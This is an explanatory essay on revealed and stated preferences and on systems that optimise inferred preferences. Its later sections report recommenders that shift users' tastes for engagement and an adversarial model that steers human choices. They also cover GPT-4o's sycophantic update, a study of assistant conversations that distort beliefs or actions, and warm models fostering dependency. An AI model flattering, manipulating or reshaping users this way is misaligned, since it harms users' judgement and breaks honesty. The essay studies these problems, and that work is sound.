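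The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes preferences to be states of mind. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains that, under his definition, a person prefers one option to another if they rank it higher after thinking about everything they consider relevant. This ranking leads to a choice only in combination with their beliefs about what the options are.

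A choice based on a false belief, like Romeo's decision to take poison, doesn't reveal the preference it seems to. This is one of Hausman's main objections to the narrow view. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that she likes wasabi would probably be wrong about what she will eat next.

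Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that beliefs matter but argues that they belong in the description of the options. On this approach, Sam chose something she took to be avocado cream, and her preference can still be just a pattern in choices between options described this way.

The narrow view is attractive partly because economists don't have to decide which psychological theory of decision-making is right. Beck replies that they can also avoid that decision by treating a preference as whatever state of a person combines with beliefs to produce choices, and leaving open how the brain does it. A preference in this sense can also explain a choice. If preferring clips just means choosing them, it explains nothing to say that someone chose clips because they prefer them.

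On both views, a platform's analyst has to know what the viewer thought they were clicking on, but a viewing log records only the item they clicked.

### Ranking only where choices agree

Even when people know exactly what the options are, they may choose differently in different circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to handle such conflicts without making any claims about the mind. They take guidance from choices "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". (In a later paper, Bernheim argues that the main alternatives, inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly, both face serious conceptual difficulties.)

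One method separates the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as the time of day, how a screen presents the options, or which one is the default. It ranks option A above option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the circumstances.

Suppose someone watches another episode when autoplay is on and goes to bed when it is off, but would rather do either than start their tax return.

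| Options | With autoplay on | With autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Episode or bed | Episode | Bed |
| Episode or tax return | Episode | Episode |
| Bed or tax return | Bed | Bed |
| All three | Episode | Bed |

The method ranks both the episode and bed above the tax return, but does not rank the episode and bed against each other. In effect, the analyst treats the user with autoplay and the user without it as two people, and records only the preferences they share.

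This ranking can never go round in a circle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. If all three were on offer, the person could not choose B because A is available, or C because B is, or A because C is. But they have to choose something, so the circle is impossible. Choices that conflict, like some of the purchases that fail the generalised axiom, leave gaps in the ranking but don't make it contradictory. (The argument assumes that the analyst knows what the person would choose from all three options, not just from each pair.)

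Bernheim and Rangel prove that any method that ranks more pairs of options than theirs will sometimes rank another available option above the one the person chose.

Bernheim and Rangel's method may leave many pairs of options unranked, though. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students how much a coffee mug was worth to them. The median was $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money, but $7.12 among those who already had the mug and could sell it back. If one person gave both answers, the method would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but couldn't rank it against amounts between the two answers, such as $5.

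The number of options can also create a gap. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. We can't tell from the choices alone whether jam or nothing is better for them. Much the same is true of a streaming subscriber who would happily watch either of two films but gives up after scrolling through hundreds.

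### Discarding misleading circumstances

To rank going to bed against watching another episode, an analyst has to discard some of the viewer's choices. Bed ranks higher if the evenings with autoplay are discarded, and the episode ranks higher if the evenings without it are. One could argue that the viewer never really made a decision on the autoplay evenings, but also that they stopped on the other evenings only because finding the remote was a bother.

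Choices made at different times create the same difficulty. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust a choice made in advance, because temptation has less influence at a distance. Others would trust the choice made in the moment, because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards supports this conclusion, since even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to separate their goals from their mistakes.

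Allcott and colleagues estimated how much social media use comes from self-control problems by treating people's advance plans as a better guide to what they want than their choices in the moment. Someone who trusts the choices more could accept all of the data and still reject the estimate.

Discarding choices can therefore turn an incomplete ranking into a useful one, but the ranking no longer depends on choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state their reasons for discarding a choice and to use objective criteria where possible. A false belief is a fairly good reason. If a viewer kept watching because they thought stopping would lose their place in the series, we can discount that choice whether or not we think they should have gone to bed earlier.

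Bernheim and Rangel admit that if an analyst considered every conceivable situation, choices might be so inconsistent that they would give almost no guidance. For example, a platform that tried enough designs might find one that got our viewer to open the tax return instead of going to bed or watching an episode. The tax return would then no longer rank below either of them.

A platform that never turns autoplay off has the opposite problem. Its records contain no conflicting choices, so an analyst who relied on them would conclude that users prefer watching the next episode to going to bed.

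It isn't always clear what counts as a circumstance, either. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. When a person chooses is a fact about their choosing, so it is a circumstance. Autoplay is partly a circumstance, because it spares the viewer a decision, and partly a feature of the option, because it lets the story continue without a break, which the viewer might enjoy even if a friend had picked the programme.

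### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to count only reflective preferences, the ones people would have with enough information and thought. The economist John Harsanyi called these "true" preferences, to distinguish them from the preferences people show in their behaviour.

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test along these lines, in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks through the relevant facts, and the desires that survive count as rational. In 1986, Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

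A fully informed viewer would already know everything in the documentary, and so might not want to watch it. Railton's version avoids this odd result because that viewer could still want their less informed self to watch it.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler brought a similar idea into policy. According to Infante and colleagues, Sunstein and Thaler defend "nudges", such as displaying fruit more prominently in a cafeteria, as helping people make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification" because the analyst tries to recover people's preferences by removing the mistakes from their choices.

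Critics of preference purification, which tries to infer people's true preferences by correcting their choices for mistakes, object that it treats each person as an inner rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Its supporters assume that this agent has complete and consistent preferences, but don't explain psychologically how it would arrive at them.

Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but makes no errors and has perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still find no answer to how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If so, he makes no mistake in following his inclination and taking whichever is at the front. A perfectly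 rational version of our viewer might likewise have no fixed preference between clips and documentaries.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent is the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, although some economists might identify the two. System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into trouble, so it may not be able to produce a full set of preferences by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with an impulsive and a reflective self relies on a division similar to the one between System 1 and System 2.

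Some choices are clearly mistakes. If several energy companies sell an identical product, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has chosen badly, because everyone can agree that paying less is better. There is no such agreed standard for choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar, or between a comedy and a film about glaciers.

Hausman, one of those Infante and colleagues criticise, has a partial answer. He thinks preferences are often good evidence of what makes a life go well, even though satisfying them isn't itself what makes it go well. An analyst could then correct for a known distortion to get better evidence, without assuming that the person has a complete set of underlying preferences. In their reply to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

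Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers another defence, arguing that preference purification requires only attitudes that fit together, not good reasoning. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but it may not determine what the cafeteria should do, because Joe's preferences would be consistent whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

Infante and colleagues don't object to analysts reconciling conflicting choices for practical purposes, as long as they don't claim to have discovered what people really want. This position suits recommender systems, which have to rank something first even when a user has no settled preference.

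### Problems with what people say

A platform could avoid much of this by asking people what they want and believing their answers, but stated preferences are no more reliable in general than revealed ones.

People may give answers that make them look good. A viewer who asks for more science and less gossip could be describing the person they would like to be, even if nobody else will see the answer.

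People can also state a preference without having to act on it. Stafford notes that people say they want a town centre with independent bookshops, but the shops go bust because people order books online. Someone can say in a survey that they want the shops without taking the bus into town or paying a higher price.

People can also fail to act on a preference they stated sincerely. Stafford retells the economist George Akerlof's story of a used-car market in which a buyer would pay $14,000 for a sound car and $10,000 for a defective one, but can't tell which is which. If she thinks half the cars are sound, she might offer $12,000. But owners of sound cars won't sell for less than $14,000, so only owners of defective cars would accept. Once she realises this, she offers $10,000 and gets a defective car, even though she was telling the truth when she said she wanted a sound one. A viewer who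 can't tell a careful documentary from a shoddy one before pressing play faces a similar problem.

The form of a question can reverse the answer. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people who chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one still put a higher price on the large one. A survey that asked users which of two feeds they would choose could therefore favour a different feed from a survey that asked what they would pay for each.

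The time of day can also affect what people choose, even when they are choosing for the future. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, regardless of when the snack would arrive. A user who sets their preferences for next week's feed late at night might be influenced in a similar way, though neither choice is necessarily an error.

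Questions about well-being have the same problem. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time, according to research that Infante and colleagues cite. A survey about screen time could therefore make screen time seem more important to people's happiness than it is.

People may also stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses such adaptive preferences, like that of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If celebrity news is all someone has ever seen in their own language, they may say that they don't want anything else. Their behaviour wouldn't reveal more, because it has adapted too. Elster is less troubled when people deliberately learn to want what they can get, because they control the change.

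Even a sincere, well-considered answer can easily be misread. Suppose a viewer's ideal week would have documentaries on two evenings and comedies on five, but their app recommends comedies every night. If asked in a survey what they want more of, they will truthfully say documentaries. If the app then recommends documentaries every night, its recommendations will match their ideal on two evenings instead of five.

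People who ask for documentaries may value light entertainment because it helps them relax or gives them something to watch with their children. They may not think to mention this in a survey, especially if they already get plenty of it. Following people's answers can also have effects they didn't ask for, such as the loss of posts from the other political side in the Twitter audit.

### When people reconsider their choices

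Showing a person that two of their preferences conflict can reveal which one they stand by. The statistician Leonard Savage did this to himself in the 1950s, using imaginary gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Infante and colleagues go through the example.

| Pair | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| One | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
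| Two | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

Given two pairs of gambles, Savage first preferred the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so both decisions depended on the same 11 tickets. He decided he had made an error and switched to the safer gamble in the second pair. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

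Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly students, a similar opportunity with small lotteries for real money. Participants first decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that if you pick the black lottery from black, grey and white, you also pick it when only black and grey are available. If they accepted a rule, their payment could depend on a choice made for them using that rule. About 85 per cent accepted each of the six standard rules.

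Participants then made 33 choices that the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant where their choices conflicted with the rules they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. To check whether people were accepting rules just to please them, the researchers had also offered the opposite of each rule, such as switching from black to grey when white is no longer available. Only about 10 per cent of participants accepted these.

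| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Other | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they sided with the rule nearly four times out of five. This supports treating many of the original choices as mistakes by the participants' own standards. It also shows that we can learn something about what people want from a principle they endorse, even if the principle doesn't predict what they do.

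However, the result varied a lot between rules. People changed their choices in 78 per cent of conflicts with the rule about black and grey lotteries, but in only 29 per cent of conflicts with the most popular rule, which favours the lottery with the better chance of reaching every prize level. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people disagreed with that rule in practice or found it harder to see how they had broken it.

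Some participants may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment where rejecting a rule cost $1, participants left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of their last.

In a larger online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested one of the more complicated rules, that mixing the same third lottery into two options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 31 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24 per cent. The figures for the opposite rule were almost the same, at 31 and 22 per cent. If people are as willing to revise their choices to fit a bad rule as a good one, a revision isn't strong evidence of what they want.

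People who scored below average on a test of reasoning were also more likely to change their choices than to drop the standard rule (36 per cent versus 17 per cent). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. This may be because people who find the problem difficult defer to the rule.

Another way to show people their conflicts is to break their inconsistent answers about hypothetical choices into simpler steps before asking them to think again, as Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". Explaining a rule may help people see what they already wanted, but it may also persuade them to want something new.

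These experiments also test whether preferences are consistent, not whether they are right. A viewer who asks for documentaries on Sunday but watches clips all week could become consistent by watching more documentaries or by no longer asking for them.

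## What happens when a system optimises the preferences it inferred

A platform can only optimise something it can measure, such as engagement, whichever of a person's preferences ought to count. Engagement is usually related to what people want, but a measure that describes users fairly well can be a poor guide to what to show them, because the items with the highest scores tend to be those whose scores most exaggerate their value. Showing people those items may also change what they want.

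### Picking the highest scores

Suppose an item's engagement E is the sum of V, the value people want from it, and B, the bait that keeps them clicking or watching without giving them anything they want. Across a platform's items, V and B are jointly normal with mean zero, so a negative number means below average. V has variance 1 and B has variance 4, so items differ more in bait than in value.

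The platform sees only E. Its best estimate of an item's value is

expected V = E × (covariance of V and E) / (variance of E).

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

If value and bait are independent, the covariance of value (V) and engagement (E) is 1, and the variance of E is 1 + 4 = 5. Items with an engagement of 5 have an average value of 5 × 1/5 = 1, and the other 4 points are bait on average. Ranking by engagement still helps people, but the expected gain in value is only a fifth of the gain in engagement.

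Now suppose that items with more bait tend to have less value, with a covariance of −1.5. The variance of E falls to 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and the covariance of V and E becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. An item with an engagement of 4 has an expected value of 4 × (−0.5)/2 = −1, so people would be better off with an item picked at random.

The results get further apart as the platform selects from more items. This table gives the expected value of the top item.

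| Items to choose from | Ranked by engagement, independent | Ranked by engagement, covariance −1.5 | Ranked by value itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | −0.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.12 | −0.89 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | −1.15 | 3.24 |

A platform can move from the second column to the third without changing its ranking. If video makers learn that the ranking favours engagement, they may put their effort into thumbnails and cliffhangers instead of research. An analyst comparing engagement with value would find a correlation of 0.45 before this change and −0.35 after it.

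A measure that tracks value closely across all items can still fail among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose engagement equals value exactly, except that one item in a thousand is a hoax, which is no better or worse than other items on average but gets 10 extra points of engagement. The correlation between engagement and value is 0.95. The top 1 per cent of items by engagement have an average value of 2.4, because nine tenths of them are excellent. But the top 0.1 per cent are nearly all hoaxes, and their average value is about zero.

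### Recommendations that change tastes

In these examples, people want the same things whatever the platform shows them. If tastes can change, a system that maximises engagement over a long period may increase it by making people easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explores this possibility with simulated users.

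Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items whose directions were closer to their taste. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered a mix of items, the user picked one by the logit rule, and their taste then shifted. Users tended to move towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. All users' tastes started near 130 degrees. Those whose tastes reached 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

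The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step only. They trained another to maximise engagement over the whole period, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest total reward. They then scored each system's recommendations against users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

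| Tastes used for scoring | Next step only | Whole period | Whole period, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement (the first row) would choose the system that planned over the whole period. But that system had driven users to one small region of the circle, and the value of its recommendations was slightly negative when judged by users' starting tastes. The system that planned one step ahead had a similar but weaker effect.

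For the last column, Carroll and colleagues added the other two scores to the training goal, which penalised the system for moving users away from those tastes. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised system. They describe this loss as slight, but it would matter to a company paid by advertisers.

A real platform can't observe tastes, so the researchers also trained a neural network to estimate them from records of what users saw and chose. A penalised recommender trained on this model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. The network also ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the damage the unpenalised system did. Judged by users' starting tastes, it gave that system a score of 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. A platform that used such a model to audit its own feed could therefore greatly underestimate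 how much the feed shifted users' tastes.

The simulation shows that an incentive to change people can arise without anybody intending it, but not how often real recommenders change people. The researchers set up an environment where the system did better by changing users, and they had to assume they knew how tastes lead to choices, which can't be established from behaviour. Random recommendations are also only a stand-in for leaving someone alone, since weeks of looking at random posts might well change a person's interests too.

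### Which version of a person to serve

The penalty gives weight to a person's earlier preferences. Whether that is right depends on how those preferences changed. The main example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences but turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at 100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen breaks even on the second conspiracy theory and gains from the third onwards.

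Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the numbers could describe someone who hates their first run and comes to love running, and many people would then side with the later self. So a system can't work out which Bob to serve from a record of his reactions, even a complete one.

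Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. If the assistant serves his original ambition, it will keep encouraging him to write while he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement a system should follow, and find a problem with each.

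| Whose judgement counts | Objection |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to turn Bob into a believer |
| The person at the end | Earlier selves' objections count for nothing, so the system may change the person in any way that leaves them satisfied |
| The person at the start | The system resists later changes of mind and makes the poet miserable |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and may still push the poet into writing |
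| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | The system may be unable to do much |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | The system may choose clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
| One version chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| Every version they could become, each of whom must find the system at least as good as no system | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable option |

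People sometimes want a system to change them. A student using a tutoring program hopes to develop new interests and abilities, and a person talking to a therapy chatbot may hope to stop wanting something. Forbidding influence would prevent this help, but permitting it requires distinguishing good changes from bad ones, which again raises the question of whose judgement counts.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist, though they have not proved that every possible rule fails. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. A friend would probably refuse to feed Bob's interest in conspiracies and might encourage the runner. A system would need to make similar judgements for millions of people, based mostly on their clicks.

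Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple case with one irreversible change of preferences, a system that adds up reactions will always cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher average scores. That result favours short planning, but clickbait is a reason to plan further ahead, because it raises engagement now and makes users trust the recommendations less later. Only a longer-term system takes that loss of trust into account. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

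### Steering choices without knowing what people want

A system may be able to influence what people do by predicting how they respond, without recovering their goals. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested this on people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020).

Researchers used a recurrent neural network, a model that predicts the next step in a sequence from the previous ones, to learn how people make choices. They then trained an opponent to push those choices towards a set target, such as picking one option more often. The opponent was trained against the network, so it could try many strategies before being used on people.

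Dezfouli and colleagues tried this in three tasks and report that the opponent succeeded in all of them. In the first, people repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards, which the computer set before each choice. The second tested whether people could hold back a response, for example by pressing a button for one symbol but not for another. The third involved a social decision.

These were short laboratory tasks with a clear target, so the results are weak evidence about how well a feed could steer someone over months. But they do show a problem for revealed preference. Someone in the first task might choose an option mainly because the opponent had timed that option's rewards to bring them back. An analyst who saw only the choices could conclude that the person preferred that option, when they had just wanted rewards throughout.

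### When approval ratings replace clicks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also learn from users' reactions. A user can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies side by side. The choice reveals a preference between the two replies shown. A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but developers use it much as platforms use clicks. It is easy to collect, and it records what someone thought of a reply before they experienced its consequences.

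On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

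A small example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks for comments on a bad business plan.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total, 30% weight on approval | Total, 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Training favours the flattering reply once user approval gets more than 40 per cent of the weight. This can happen even if nobody decides that flattery is good, and each signal can be reasonable by itself. For example, OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

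Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

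In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The statement is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so the statement can't show how much the ratings contributed. Users' reactions in the two days after the release also helped alert OpenAI to the problem, so feedback from a wide range of people can correct a mistake caused partly by feedback from a small trial.

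### Ratings of conversations that may mislead

The GPT-4o case concerns one faulty update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general link between approval and conversations that might leave people worse off. They studied Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked.

The researchers looked for three kinds of risk. A conversation can distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming their suspicion that their neighbours are spying on them. It can distort their value judgements, as when the assistant decides for them whether their partner is a bad person. It can distort their actions, for example if they send a message the assistant wrote that doesn't express what they care about. The researchers used another Claude model to rate the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. They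 also had it look for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying they regretted following the advice.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8 per cent were thumbs-up.

| Conversations in the feedback data | Thumbs-up rate compared with the overall rate |
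|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that weren't their own | Substantially lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Substantially lower |

The difference between beliefs and actions makes sense. Someone who sends a scripted message to an ex-partner and gets blocked may soon realise it was a mistake. But someone who comes to believe in a plot against them feels the assistant has helped them see the truth, so thumbs-up ratings would be least useful in the cases where users are most misled.

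But part of this pattern follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They used regret as one of the main signs that someone had acted against their values, and a person who tells an assistant "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They also counted statements such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of distorted belief, and people who say such things tend to approve of the assistant's response.

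Timing could also explain some of the higher ratings. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over roughly the same period. If all of these conversations had taken place in October 2025 and users had rated them like everything else that month, timing alone would have put their thumbs-up rate 3.9 percentage points above the overall rate. The researchers found that the pattern held across subject areas, which makes topic a less likely explanation, but a comparison within each month would be more convincing.

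People also choose whether to leave a rating, and they may do so mainly when a conversation was unusually good or bad. The researchers didn't know how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The data are observational, so they can't show that distortion causes approval.

### How common the severe cases are

The feedback data can't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use, so Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, selected whether or not anyone had rated them.

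Severe potential was rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate potential was more common, and the risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

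The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and actions in 0.018 per cent (about 1 in 5,600). They found no such cases for value judgements in this sample. These figures probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets an action may never return to the conversation to mention it. However, the automatic ratings are imprecise. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

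Users usually took an active part, asking the assistant what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and often accepting the answer without objection. In revealed-preference terms, they wanted someone else to decide. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Asking for a script before a difficult phone call can be sensible, and the person may still be glad of it years later.

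### Training on more than ratings

If assistants learned only from approval ratings, training would probably push them steadily towards such replies. Developers now use much more than ratings, including artificial examples based on written principles for how a model should behave. They often use ratings indirectly, by training a preference model to predict which reply people would prefer and then using it to score new replies during the assistant's training.

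Sharma and colleagues tested one of these models, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that tempted an assistant to confirm a false belief, pass a moral judgement or take over a decision. For each conversation, they generated 32 replies and checked which the preference model scored highest. Choosing the top reply from a larger set applies stronger selection, as in the example of value and bait.

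Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of replies that encouraged distortion. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the preference model would pick up users' apparent liking for such replies and strongly favour them. But the model didn't protect against them either, since one that reliably detected the problem would have made them rarer.

But some of the replies that counted as encouraging distortion look harmless. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten by the afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.838 to a reply that told them to eat, take a break and return to their report, and −0.139 to one that gave much the same advice but ended by asking what sounded more doable. The researchers' method counted the direct reply as taking over the decision, but many people in that position would want to be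 told to eat. The researchers also found that their automatic grader sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across generations of its models, but conversations with potential for distortion became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Both trends can be real, because people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with an assistant. Users may also leave fewer ratings about basic errors as assistants make fewer of them, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

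### Wanting more while liking less

A rating after one conversation can't show how someone will feel about the assistant after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model that differed in how much they tried to form a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

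The researchers created five versions of the same model by adding different amounts of a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards or away from a trait. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant. Steering gave the researchers finer control than written instructions, and participants couldn't easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently.

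The study draws on a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more as they enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended.

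| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions about 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the warmer versions and come to like the colder ones more. A developer who compared the two on first impressions would pick the version that people still preferred after a month, but would expect nearly three times its eventual advantage.

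Sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast, rose over the month for every version, and faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reluctance to give up something familiar.

The researchers also classified people by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell. For 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming. Small random changes in the two sets of ratings will put some people in this group, so the figure doesn't mean that 23 per cent were becoming dependent. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people assigned to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern.

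The increased interest in AI companionship is the clearest evidence here that a system can change what people say they want. The researchers assigned the versions at random and accounted for participants' prior interest. So a company that trained a warm assistant on first impressions could find more demand for warm assistants the following month, and would have caused some of that demand itself. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later.

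On average, four weeks with the warmer versions had no detectable effect on adults' well-being compared with the colder ones. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warmer version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell for the warmest version, perhaps because people found it unsettling. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that peak, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. If developers keep following users' approval, this result suggests they would stop making models warmer at about the level that creates the most attachment.

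The participants had agreed to talk to the model every weekday, so the study can't show how often they would have opened it by choice. One of the few choices they had was whether to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end. Forty-four per cent did, but on average people with a warmer version were no more likely to do so than those with a colder one.

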